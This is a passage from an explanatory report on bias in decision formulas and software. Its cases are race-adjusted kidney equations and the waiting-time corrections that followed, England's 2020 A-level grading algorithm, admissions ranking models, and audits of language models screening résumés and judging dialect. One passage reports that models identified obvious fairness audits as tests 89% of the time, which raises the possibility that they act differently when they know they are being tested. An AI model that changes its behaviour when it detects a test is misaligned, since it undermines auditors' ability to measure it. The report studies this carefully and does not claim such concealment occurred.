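Muscle may still be part of the explanation. *Estimated glomerular filtration rate equations in people of self-reported black ethnicity*, a British study, noted that nobody had formally tested the idea, but cited an American cohort in which adding measures of body composition to the formula cut the racial difference from 20% to 3.3%. That fits the muscle theory fairly well, but it also suggests that race was a crude substitute for measuring the body. A frail Black patient and a Black weightlifter got the same multiplier, and a white weightlifter got none. The kidney formula used race as a proxy, unlike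 the postcode example, where other information stood in for race.

This history shows little sign of ill will. According to Mohottige and colleagues, the 1999 equation was seen as an advance for equity because its data included Black patients and it was more accurate for them than its 1976 predecessor. But the multiplier raised estimated kidney function for Black people, a group with two to four times the kidney failure rate of white people.

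### The race-free equation

In July 2020 the two main American kidney organisations set up a joint task force on the use of race. It considered 26 ways of estimating GFR and heard from patients and doctors. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, a review for pharmacists, reports that the task force recommended a new equation for immediate use in every American laboratory.

The Collaboration had produced this equation in 2021 by refitting its earlier data without race. For the same man, it is 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age, which gives 19.7.

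| Equation | eGFR of a 50-year-old man with creatinine of 3.6 | Creatinine at which his eGFR reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, not Black | 18.5 | 3.4 |
| 2009, Black | 21.4 | 3.8 |
| 2021, everyone | 19.7 | 3.6 |

Black men now qualify earlier than before, and white men slightly later. The 1.9-year estimate comes from comparing the 2009 equation with and without its multiplier, so it probably overstates what Black patients gain from the 2021 equation.

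Some hospitals had already taken the simpler option of deleting the multiplier. The Collaboration compared the estimates from each option with directly measured GFR in 4,050 people from separate studies. The table shows the median errors, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
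| 2009, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, creatinine only | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high |

Removing race from the creatinine equation reversed the direction of the error for Black patients but left its size about the same. The error for everyone else grew, and the gap between the two groups' errors rose from about 3 points to about 7.5.

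### The case for keeping race

Williams (2023) argues the opposite in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*. A patient's true GFR is what matters medically, and Williams says the old formulas led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR. On this view, the multiplier made the test fair, and a formula that ignores race leads to different treatment for equally ill people.

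The errors in the table give this argument some support, but they are much weaker evidence about transplants, because only 14 of the 579 Black participants had a measured GFR below 30. If the old equation was accurate on average for people with a GFR near 20, a Black patient who waited longer to qualify was no sicker than a white patient who qualified at the same estimate. If it overstated Black patients' kidney function in that range too, they did lose time. The Collaboration's comparison is not enough to determine which is true.

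Williams also warns that the new equation could remove a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease from 5.51 million adults who are not Black. The Collaboration projected that about 3.2 million fewer non-Black adults and about 600,000 more Black adults would be counted as having the disease. Since the new equation tends to overestimate kidney function in people who are not Black, some of them would presumably lose a correct diagnosis.

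Drug treatment raises a separate problem, because doctors reduce or withhold some drugs when eGFR is low. If doctors withhold a drug below 30, and the new equation lowers a Black patient's eGFR from 31 to 29, the patient is closer to a transplant but can no longer have the drug. Mohottige and colleagues report that supporters of the multiplier feared this would happen with metformin, a diabetes drug, and that Black patients would get too little chemotherapy or be excluded from clinical trials. For other patients, an estimate that is too high could lead a doctor to prescribe something their kidneys cannot safely handle.

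The best answer to Williams is probably a second blood test, for cystatin C. This protein also builds up when kidneys fail, and diet affects it less than it affects creatinine. The 2021 equation that uses both substances has no race term, yet the gap between the groups' errors is about as small as it was under the old creatinine equation. Its estimates were also within 30% of the measured value for more than 90% of people in both groups, and neither creatinine equation was that accurate for both. The task force wanted laboratories to use cystatin C more often, especially when a creatinine result is in doubt. The cystatin C test costs more, so most patients still get an estimate from creatinine alone.

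European laboratories have taken a different approach. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in people with diabetes, reports that their federation still supports the 2009 equation, but without separate values for Black patients. This version was the least accurate option for Black people in the American comparison. It may be more accurate in Europe, where the multiplier had been too large.

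### Giving back the waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American transplant system, banned race-based eGFR calculations from 27 July 2022. The ban helped future patients, but thousands of Black patients were already on the waiting list with start dates that depended on the old formula.

The network therefore gave transplant centres a year from 5 January 2023 to correct those dates. According to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*, centres had to find every Black candidate whose date relied on a race-based result, work out whether a race-neutral calculation would have qualified them sooner, and apply to the network for the missing waiting time.

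By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received a correction, according to HealthDay. They gained a total of 51,061 years. The median gain was 1.7 years, and the average was higher, at 2.4 years, because a few people gained a great deal. In the first six months, a quarter of the corrections were for more than 2.8 years, and the longest was 16.4 years.

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues compared transplant rates before and after the change. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that the rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings soon after the policy began, then levelled off. Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* adds that the rate rose for patients who joined the list before starting dialysis and for those who joined afterwards. About 35% of the patients with corrected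 dates (7,484 people) received a kidney during the study. This figure overstates the effect of the correction because many of them would eventually have received a kidney without it.

The rate for other patients did not change significantly, which L. Ebony Boulware, one of Mohottige's co-authors, took as a sign that the policy had not harmed them. It may still have harmed some, because moving one person up a queue moves others down. Black patients were 31% of the candidates in the study. If every extra kidney they received would otherwise have gone to someone else, the rate for other patients would have fallen by only about 2.4 per 1,000, a change that could be hard to detect. The growing supply of kidneys could also have hidden a small loss. Surgeons performed a record 28,142 kidney transplants in 2023, according to the *OPTN/SRTR 2023 Annual Data Report* (2025).

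Fewer than a third of Black candidates received any credit. Some had no earlier test to correct, because doctors discovered their disease only when their kidneys failed. Others had been tested, but nobody could find the results. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital. Of these, 109 got time back, 104 lacked the laboratory records they needed, and nine had died. Khazanchi suspects that centres with more staff were also better at finding old tests from other hospitals, which would mean that the remedy favoured their patients.

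At first, centres had to tell patients about the policy but not whether they qualified. OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* proposed that centres also tell each candidate whether they qualified and the result of any application. OPTN approved the change in June 2025, and it took effect that September.

The credit cannot help people who are never put on the transplant waiting list. ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* reports that transplant rates have begun to fall again and that experts blame the obstacles to getting listed.

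### Why hospitals could correct individual cases

The multiplier changed decisions by making Black patients wait longer to qualify than they would have under the same equation without it. Whether that delay was unjustified depends on how accurate the old estimates were near the threshold. It was easier than in the other cases to work out whom the formula had affected and by how much. Anyone with a patient's old creatinine results, age and sex can redo the calculation and see when the eGFR would have fallen to 20 without the multiplier.

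Nothing similar could be done for the patients whom the spending-based algorithm passed over. The algorithm had no race term to remove. Changing the label it was trained to predict could improve later scores, but would not reveal which patients had missed a place years earlier or what the hospital owed them. St George's, whose program also used race openly, could at least try to contact the applicants it had rejected.

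The remedy for kidney patients also depends on hospitals continuing to record race. The new equation does not use race, but only Black transplant candidates can reclaim lost waiting time, so a centre that had deleted race from its records would not know whose results to recalculate.

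## England's 2020 exam grades and prediction models in university admissions

Most English students who want to go to university take A levels at 18, usually in three subjects. Exam boards grade each subject from A* down to E, with U for a fail. Universities usually make offers before the exams, on condition that the applicant gets certain grades, so a student can lose a place because of one lower grade.

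On 18 March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, asked teachers to submit the grade each student would most likely have got and to rank the students in each subject. Ofqual's *Executive summary* (2020) reports that teachers were optimistic. Their grades would have raised the share of A*s from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how students would do on a good day.

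Ministers had told Ofqual to keep results similar to those of earlier years. Ofqual also worried that some schools had graded more generously than others, which would be unfair to students with cautious teachers. It therefore adjusted the grades with a formula, and one of its main aims was to remove this inequality between schools.

### How the formula set a grade

For most students, the formula used the teachers' ranking but ignored the grades the teachers had submitted. It predicted what share of the class should get each grade, then handed out the grades in rank order. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) gives the predicted share of a class with a particular grade or better as

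P = c + r(q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's past students who got that grade or better in the subject. The formula adjusts c for ability using GCSEs, the exams students take at 16. The share of this year's class who would reach the grade if they did as well as students nationally with similar GCSE results is q, and p is the same measure for the past students, so q − p is positive if this year's class is stronger. The term r reduces the adjustment when students' GCSE records are missing.

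Suppose Amira's teachers rank her first in a class of 25 and expect her to get an A*. Of the 75 students who took the subject at her school in the past three years, three got an A and none got an A*. Everyone has a GCSE record, so r is 1.

If this year's class has the same spread of GCSE results as past classes, q equals p and the formula predicts grades from the school's history alone. It predicts no A*s and an A for 4% of the class, or one student. Amira gets that A and cannot get an A*, however good her work is.

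Now suppose Amira's GCSE results were in the top tenth nationally, while all her classmates and all the past students were in the sixth tenth. In Ofqual's illustrative figures, 36.1% of students in the top tenth got an A*, compared with 0.2% in the sixth. Amira therefore raises the expected number of A*s in her class from zero to 0.36. The formula can only award whole grades, so this rounds to zero and she still gets an A. Her GCSE results also raise the expected number of students with an A or better from 1 to 1.75, which rounds to two. They therefore raise the second-ranked student's grade to an A without changing her own.

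Ofqual then adjusted the grade boundaries nationally, which could still move a student who had only just missed a grade.

A student could also fail because of the school's past results. In Ofqual's example of a class of 35, the student ranked last gets a U (a fail), whatever grade the teachers submitted, because four of the school's 89 past students had failed.

### Why small classes did better

Past results are a poor guide to how a class of three will do, so Ofqual relied more on teachers' grades for small classes. It measured size by the harmonic mean of n, the number of students this year, and m, the number in the past data:

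H = 2 / (1/n + 1/m)

When H was below 5, students received their teachers' grades. When it was above 15, the formula alone determined grades. In between, the teachers' grades had a weight of (15 − H)/10. For example, with 4 students this year and 12 in the past data, H is their harmonic mean, 6, so the teachers' grades have a weight of 90%.

Because teachers were optimistic, this rule raised grades in subjects with many small classes. In Latin, 72% of schools had so few students that their teachers' grades stood, and the share of students with an A or better was 19.7 percentage points above Ofqual's national prediction. In maths, only 9% of schools had that few students, and results were 0.4 points above the prediction.

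Ofqual had expected this before it saw any of the 2020 grades. In a simulation based on 2019 results, the small-class rule raised the national share of students with an A or better by 0.89 percentage points. Ofqual could have cancelled out the increase by lowering grades in larger classes, but it decided that this would be unfair to the students in them. Those students were still at a disadvantage when competing with students from small classes for the same university places.

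### What happened to the grades

The formula lowered 39.1% of the grades teachers had submitted, or about 281,000, and raised 2.2%. Nearly all the changes were by a single grade, but small reductions in several subjects could add up. *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (Noden, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) found that 10.3% of candidates dropped by three or more grades in total, which could mean BBB instead of AAA.

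Results were still better than in 2019. The table shows the share of grades that were A or A* in each type of school, for schools with entries in every year from 2018 to 2020.

| Type of school | 2018 | 2019 | 2020, using the formula | Change from 2019, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (fee-paying) | 45.8% | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 21.3% | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
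| Academy (state-funded, outside local council control) | 24.9% | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state school | 37.5% | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form or further education college | 21.6% | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |
| Other | 23.6% | 24.4% | 28.0% | +3.6 |

Independent schools gained the most in percentage points, probably in part because they teach more small classes. In relative terms, though, comprehensives gained almost as much. The share of top grades rose by about 11% from its 2019 level at independent schools, about 10% at comprehensives and less than 2% at colleges. Part of the rise at independent schools made up for a fall in 2019. Compared with 2018, their share of top grades was up 2.8 points, while the share at colleges was down 0.8 points.

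Students received these grades on 13 August 2020, the day Ofqual published the details of its method, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). The government initially defended the formula. The Department for Education's *Misleading A level claims debunked* (2020) said that Ofqual had consulted widely, with almost 4,000 responses from teachers, and that several of the major teaching unions had publicly supported the model. It also said that 96% of grades were within one grade of the teachers' own, though one grade could decide whether a student met the conditions of an offer.

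The defence ended on 17 August, four days after the results came out, with the decision to award teachers' grades instead (Ofqual, *Letter to Heads of Centre*, 2020). Students kept the formula's grade if it was higher.

The grade figures do not show how many students lost a university place. Ofqual had urged universities to be flexible, and many students who missed an offer on 13 August would have met it with their teachers' grades. Some courses could have filled up in the meantime. To measure the lasting effect, researchers would need to find out where individual applicants eventually studied.

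### Ofqual's case that the formula was fair

Ofqual found no evidence that the formula had introduced bias. It compared the gaps in grades between groups of students in 2020 with the gaps in 2018 and 2019, when students sat exams. The table shows some of the gaps in the share of grades that were A or A*, in percentage points.

| Groups compared | 2018 | 2019 | 2020, using the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
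| Highest and lowest thirds by socio-economic status | 7.8 | 7.6 | 7.3 |
| Students not eligible and eligible for free school meals | 6.8 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| White and Black students | 8.4 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Female and male students | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

Most of these changes were about as small as those between 2018 and 2019. Students eligible for free school meals, who come from low-income families, fell further behind, but the gap by socio-economic status narrowed slightly. The analysis left out maths, the most popular A level, and Ofqual had no data on family background for about 16% of the entries it studied.

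A formula based on each school's past results should roughly preserve past gaps between groups, and this one did. The analysis is good evidence that the formula did not widen these gaps much compared with exams. It provides very little evidence about whether individual students got the right grade, because group averages hide cases like Amira's. If she loses an A* she deserved and a classmate gets an A he did not deserve, their school's average hardly changes.

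Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) shows that, compared with teachers' grades, the formula reduced better-off students' results by more than poorer students' results at A and A*, while poorer students lost more at lower grades. FE News' *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level* (2020) reproduces Ofqual's later conclusion that the formula's grades would have matched the usual patterns between groups more closely than either the teachers' grades or the final grades.

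### Returning to teachers' grades

Ofqual had warned that teachers' grades would push up results, and they did. TeachingTimes' *Summer 2021 Results Analysis and Quality Assurance* (2021) reports that 25% of A-level entries in England, Wales and Northern Ireland received an A or A* in 2019, 38% in 2020, and nearly 45% in 2021, when teachers again set the grades.

The change probably helped some students at weaker schools. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021) found that results rose most at lower-attaining schools, which had more room to improve. A student like Amira could now get the A* she had been denied because of her school's past results.

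In 2021, however, inequality between schools grew. FFT Education Datalab's *A level results 2021 Ofqual's equalities analysis* (2021) reports that the gap between independent schools and academies in the share of A and A* grades was 5.1 percentage points wider than in 2019, after accounting for students' earlier results. Under the 2020 formula, this gap had grown by 3.0 points, although that figure does not account for earlier results. Booth's *A level results 2021 attainment gap widens for black and poorer pupils* (2021) reports that the gap between students eligible for free school meals and their peers also widened by 1.42 points between 2019 and 2021.

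Teachers' judgement may not have caused these increases. Students had missed months of normal schooling by then, and poorer students may have missed more. Booth reports that Ofqual could not separate the effects of lost learning and teachers' grading. Still, the 2021 results are a reason to doubt that scrapping the formula made grades more equal overall.

### Predicting who will succeed at university

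Some American universities use models to predict whether a student will do well or graduate. *Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2023) found that such models were less accurate for racially minoritised students, and that common methods of reducing bias mostly failed to remove the difference.

As with COMPAS, the harm depends on how the institution uses the prediction. A wrong prediction of failure could lead a university to reject an applicant, or only to offer a student tutoring they did not need.

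Removing race from an admissions model can reduce the share of admitted students who are Black. Kleinberg and colleagues used data on American students to simulate admissions based on predicted college grades. They compared models while holding the share of admitted students who would go on to have low grades at 14%. Black students made up 7% of those admitted under a model that ignored race and 19% under a model that used it.

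The model that used race could account for differences in how high school records related to college performance. It placed some students in the lowest-risk tenth whom the other model had placed in the second-highest-risk tenth. In this simulation, a college could admit many more Black students without increasing the share of admitted students who would struggle.

### Ranking applicants with and without race

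In June 2023 the US Supreme Court effectively banned colleges from considering race in admissions. *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, by Lee, Harvey and colleagues, examines how the ruling might affect software that ranks applicants. It uses data from 59,833 applications to a selective, engineering-focused university. The university had used test scores to decide which applications to read first, but switched to scores from a machine-learning model when it made the tests optional during the pandemic.

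The researchers trained a similar model on three years of admissions decisions. They then ranked the 15,540 people who applied in the 2022–23 cycle and looked at the top fifth. The table shows how this group's make-up changed when they removed information from the model. "Minority applicants" means Black, Latino, Native American or Pacific Islander applicants.

| What the model could use | Minority applicants | Low-income applicants | First in their family to attend college |
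|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 53% | 31% | 27% |
| Everything except intended major | 52% | 32% | 29% |
| Everything except race | 20% | 26% | 26% |
| Only things applicants can control | 15% | 16% | 11% |
| *All applicants, for comparison* | 16% | 32% | 20% |

Removing race cut the share of minority applicants by 62% but hardly changed the group's academic record. Among those who submitted test scores, the average rose from the 97.0th percentile to the 97.8th, roughly the difference between 1480 and 1490 on the SAT.

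The drop was so large because the model was trained on decisions the university made while it could still consider race, and 51% of the people it admitted in 2022–23 were minority applicants. The full model reproduced that policy, much as the program at St George's reproduced its assessors' prejudice, but the model without race could not. Minority applicants still made up a slightly larger share of the race-blind ranking's top fifth than of all applicants, so that ranking put them at a disadvantage only by comparison with the earlier policy. Someone who thinks that policy was unfair to other applicants would not count the drop as a harm.

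Chance also had a large effect on the ranking. Lee and colleagues trained the full model 1,000 times on slightly different samples of the same data. Only 9% of applicants were in the top fifth almost every time, so more than half of the places in any one version's top fifth went to people whom other versions might have left out. When the researchers removed race from the model, the 9% fell to 5%, and the share of applicants whose result depended on the sample rose from 31% to 42%.

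### From the ranking to the decision

It is unclear how much these rankings affect who gets in. Lee and colleagues assume that admissions officers fill the class as they read, so there may be no places left when they reach a good applicant near the bottom of the pile. They based this on conversations with the university's admissions staff but could not measure the effect. In the experiment described at the start, a more favourable score made no meaningful difference to an applicant's chances, which is a reason for caution. But that experiment randomised the scores officers saw, which may matter less than whether they reach an applicant's file while places remain.

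Enrolment figures cannot settle the question either. Many selective colleges, though not all, reported fewer minority students after the Supreme Court's decision, and some reported very large falls. The ban also changed what human readers could consider, so any fall could have happened without ranking software.

The University of Texas at Austin used a model called GRADE to score applicants to a graduate programme. Reviewers quickly checked applicants with very high or very low scores and concentrated on the uncertain cases. If the model wrongly gave someone a very low score, reviewers were likely to pay less attention to that person's file. According to Lee and colleagues, the university stopped using GRADE in 2020 after widespread concern that it reinforced historical biases.

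### Software that reads essays

Application essays contain clues about an applicant's background that are hard to remove. Lee and colleagues cite a 2020 study by A. J. Alvero and others, which found that even simple language software could distinguish between essays by applicants of different genders and income levels. A model trained on past decisions could therefore favour richer applicants even if it isn't given data on family income. Today's language models can presumably detect subtler clues.

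Using essays does not necessarily increase inequality. In a later study, also cited by Lee and colleagues, adding essays to a model that supported admissions decisions improved the gender balance of the applicants it favoured and had no significant effect on racial diversity.

A program that scores essays would be harder to audit than the one at St George's, where Collier only had to change an applicant's race and sex. Auditors could change the name on an essay, but the text might still reveal the applicant's background by mentioning a parent's night shifts or a summer spent sailing. Rewriting those passages might also change the quality of the essay, so a different score would not prove bias.

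A randomised trial could avoid this problem. A university could show the software's essay scores to admissions officers for some applications and hide them for others, then compare who got in. The essay studies that Lee and colleagues cite examined what software could infer from essays or which applicants it would favour, so they cannot show whether using the software changed anyone's chances of admission.

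## Software that reads résumés

Amazon developed a program to rate job applicants and later abandoned it. The program had learned from past applications and marked down signs that an applicant was a woman. Like the program at St George's, it repeated a bias in its data, although nobody at Amazon had written the penalty as a rule. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the case, which became public in 2018, eventually led to widespread interest in preventing such bias.

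Employers now also use large language models to summarise résumés, score applicants and recommend whom to interview. These models learn from huge amounts of text instead of one company's files, so they could pick up prejudices from society at large. Developers then train them further, often on human feedback, which could remove, hide or overcorrect for those prejudices.

Early tests, on models that are now old, were discouraging. Researchers at the University of Washington reported in 2024 that three models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11% of the time, and never favoured Black men's names over white men's. All three were embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers and rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. Audits of chat models differed on which group was favoured. Young and Matthews cite one in which hiring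 emails favoured white over Hispanic applicants, and another, with 750,000 prompts, in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured white women's names.

### How employers treat matched applications

The realistic comparison for résumé-reading software is with human employers, whose behaviour economists have measured with *correspondence audits*. In these audits, researchers send employers matched applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the name. If one group gets more replies, qualifications cannot explain the difference.

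Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published the best-known audit in 2004. They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, and those with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives this difference as about 3.2 percentage points, compared with a callback rate of 6.5% for résumés with Black names.

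Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters published a much larger audit in 2022, of about 83,000 applications to 108 of America's biggest companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues put the gap at 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation. Keita and colleagues also cite a review of more than 140 studies in 30 countries, which found that racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring was widespread and had changed little over time.

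Gaps in percentage points can mislead when employers' callback rates differ. If an employer calls back 6.5% of Black applicants, a two-point gap makes a white applicant 31% more likely to hear back. If it calls back 50%, the same gap makes a white applicant only 4% more likely to hear back.

### The same experiment on language models

Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with 14 language models in place of employers. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of applicants for each, making 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They gave each model one applicant at a time and asked for a yes or no on offering a phone interview.

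Only pairs in which the two applicants get different answers contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in 1,396 pairs, choosing only the white-named applicant in 953 and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The difference of 510 pairs, out of 24,024, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names, about the same as the human gap in the 2022 audit.

Of the 13 models released in 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. In the gender test, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, while ten of the 12 newer models favoured women. The table shows some of the results, in percentage points.

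| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overshot, producing a preference for minority names, and then came closer to neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this account. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no measurable gap. Other developers' models fit it less well. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, still favoured Black names by 1.60 points. The study's evidence of the older bias also comes from only one model.

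A preference for Black names is also unequal treatment, and Gao and colleagues consider bias in either direction undesirable. But it does not reinforce the inequality that the field experiments found. If an employer that favours white names by two points used one of these newer models for its first screening of résumés, and the model behaved as it did in the test, the gap would close or reverse.

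The results might differ in practice. The prompt gave the employer, job title, location and date but not the duties of the job. Commercial screening software, such as the Workday product that is the subject of a lawsuit, may also add its own instructions and data. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias failed once the prompts included realistic context. Interview rates then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points.

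### Five newer models and 36 comparisons

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, September 2026) tested five newer models, three proprietary (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two open-weight (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3). The models received 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. Each field had 12 basic profiles, and each profile appeared under 40 names, which signalled white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women. A model rated a profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, or ranked four profiles.

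Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the form of the question changes the direction of the bias. In an earlier study of charitable aid, models had favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. They found no such reversal, and none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference between groups.

With 36 comparisons and the usual 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about two apparent effects, so Vohra and Ravikiran applied a correction that requires stronger evidence for each one. Without the correction, they would have reported a small hiring advantage for Black names, of 0.047 points on the five-point rating scale.

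In an obvious audit, where four otherwise identical profiles carried names associated with different races, the models ranked the profiles equal every time. When the researchers later showed a model the request it had been given and asked what it was for, the model called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The models also tied every set of profiles that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and were just as likely to call those a fairness test, so these results do not show that the models were hiding a preference.

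A tie between identical profiles reveals little, so Vohra and Ravikiran also disguised the audit by spreading the names across profiles of varying quality. Models described these rankings as bias tests only 2% of the time, and the researchers found no reliable racial gap. With more hiring data, they could rule out a ranking penalty larger than 0.052 places. List order seemed to matter at least as much as race, since candidates gained 0.11 places from appearing first.

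### What the null results rule out

Across the five models Vohra and Ravikiran tested, the shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval extended no further than half a point in either direction. At least for these profiles, that rules out an average gap as large as the one the 2022 field experiment found in human behaviour.

The evidence on smaller effects is weaker. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether their method could detect bias by planting artificial gaps in the triage rankings. They measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish a gap one-fifth that size from zero. Small ranking penalties in lending and triage therefore remain possible.

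A name can change a yes-or-no decision only for an applicant near the borderline. If a model accepts seven of 12 profiles and rejects the other five whatever the name, the test will show no gap, even if the model would treat borderline applicants very unequally. Twelve profiles may include few borderline applicants, so Gao and colleagues' much larger set of pairs is a useful complement.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs. The study varied qualifications as well as names, because a model whose output did not depend on the résumé at all would also show no bias. Fifteen experts reviewed the job descriptions and the intended order of the qualifications. Numerical scores generally distinguished stronger from weaker qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions did. Names had little or no effect, whether they signalled race, ethnicity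 or, for Indian applicants, caste. However, when a model compared two résumés, its choice depended significantly on which one came first.

Averages can hide differences that cancel out. In Gao and colleagues' audit, Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to 15% of the pairs, but its average gap was only three points because many of the differences went in opposite directions. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of instability in nearly a million résumé summaries by four models. Each summary had three factual sentences and one assessing the applicant's fit for the job.

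Changing the name on a résumé hardly affected the facts in the summary. It changed the wording of the assessment slightly more than rerunning the same prompt did, especially in the open-source models. When a language model then judged candidates from these summaries, some decisions changed with the name, but no group consistently gained or lost. Such changes would not by themselves widen a gap between groups, but they are unfair to anyone who loses an interview because of their name, and an audit of group averages could miss them.

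### Audits that still find a gap

Keita and colleagues found a more consistent difference when they asked models to estimate pay. Their November 2026 study used 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions for men and women from six racial or ethnic groups. All 12 versions of a résumé had the same work history, education and skills. Five models estimated a salary for each applicant, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year.

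These versions differed in wording as well as name. The researchers used words such as "decisive" in the men's versions and "empathetic" in the women's, to reflect how people often describe men and women. They then separated the effects of the name and the wording in an experiment with 300 résumés and four of the models.

When the descriptive words stayed the same, a male name, title and pronouns raised the ordinary recruiter's estimate in three of the four models, by $911 to $1,208. In the senior role, they raised it significantly in only one model, Llama. The words associated with men raised the estimate in every model and both roles. An applicant's gender therefore explains only part of the main gap, and some of the rest comes from descriptions that a real applicant might not use.

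An audit of yes-or-no decisions could not detect this problem, because a model may recommend interviewing both applicants and still suggest different salaries. If an employer used the estimates to set starting pay and then gave everyone the same percentage raises, a 2% gap would last as long as both employees stayed. But the five models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini and none of the leading models of 2026, and the study didn't test whether any employer would follow the estimates.

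The wording of a job advertisement can also produce a gap. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested six language models small enough to run on an ordinary computer. The prompts stated each candidate's gender or race outright, and the models rated how well the job suited the candidate. Advertisements with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the ratings for women, while words such as "collaborative" and "supportive" partly reversed the penalty. In the main comparison, the job titles changed along with the wording, so they may account for some of the effect.

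In the test for race, the job titles stayed the same, but advertisements that asked for "seamless cultural fit" or a "polished professional style" produced much lower ratings for candidates who were not white. The model might have been predicting, perhaps correctly, that such employers would discriminate. If a job site used these ratings to choose which vacancies to show people, minority job seekers might never see those jobs.

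These results are compatible with the null results from name audits because Kitahara and Yamaguchi used much smaller models, stated race directly, and asked how well a job suited a person rather than whether the person deserved an interview.

### Judging people by their dialect

Deleting names from résumés may not hide applicants' identity from a model. Young and Matthews cite a study of nine open-weight models in which the prose of anonymised résumés still revealed it. Dialect is one possible clue, and models seem to react to it very differently than they do to names.

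In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave a language model tweets in African American English or standard American English and measured which adjectives, jobs or verdicts it associated with the writer. African American English has its own consistent grammar, in which "they be feeling", for example, describes something habitual. The researchers adapted their method from sociolinguistic studies in which people hear recordings in different dialects and judge the speakers. Some of the tweets were matched pairs with the same meaning, and none of the prompts mentioned race.

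All the models tested, including GPT-4, associated African American English with less prestigious jobs. The jobs most strongly associated with it included cook, soldier and guard. Those with the weakest association, such as professor and economist, mostly require a university degree. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English.

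Asking the models directly about race would have given the opposite impression. GPT-4's strongest associations with African Americans included "intelligent" and "ambitious", but its strongest associations with African American English included "suspicious" and "aggressive". Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had additional training on human feedback. The newer model described African Americans more favourably, but its associations with the dialect had not clearly improved.

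Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One experiment changed the name in a short biography, and another changed the dialect of a short self-introduction without changing its content.

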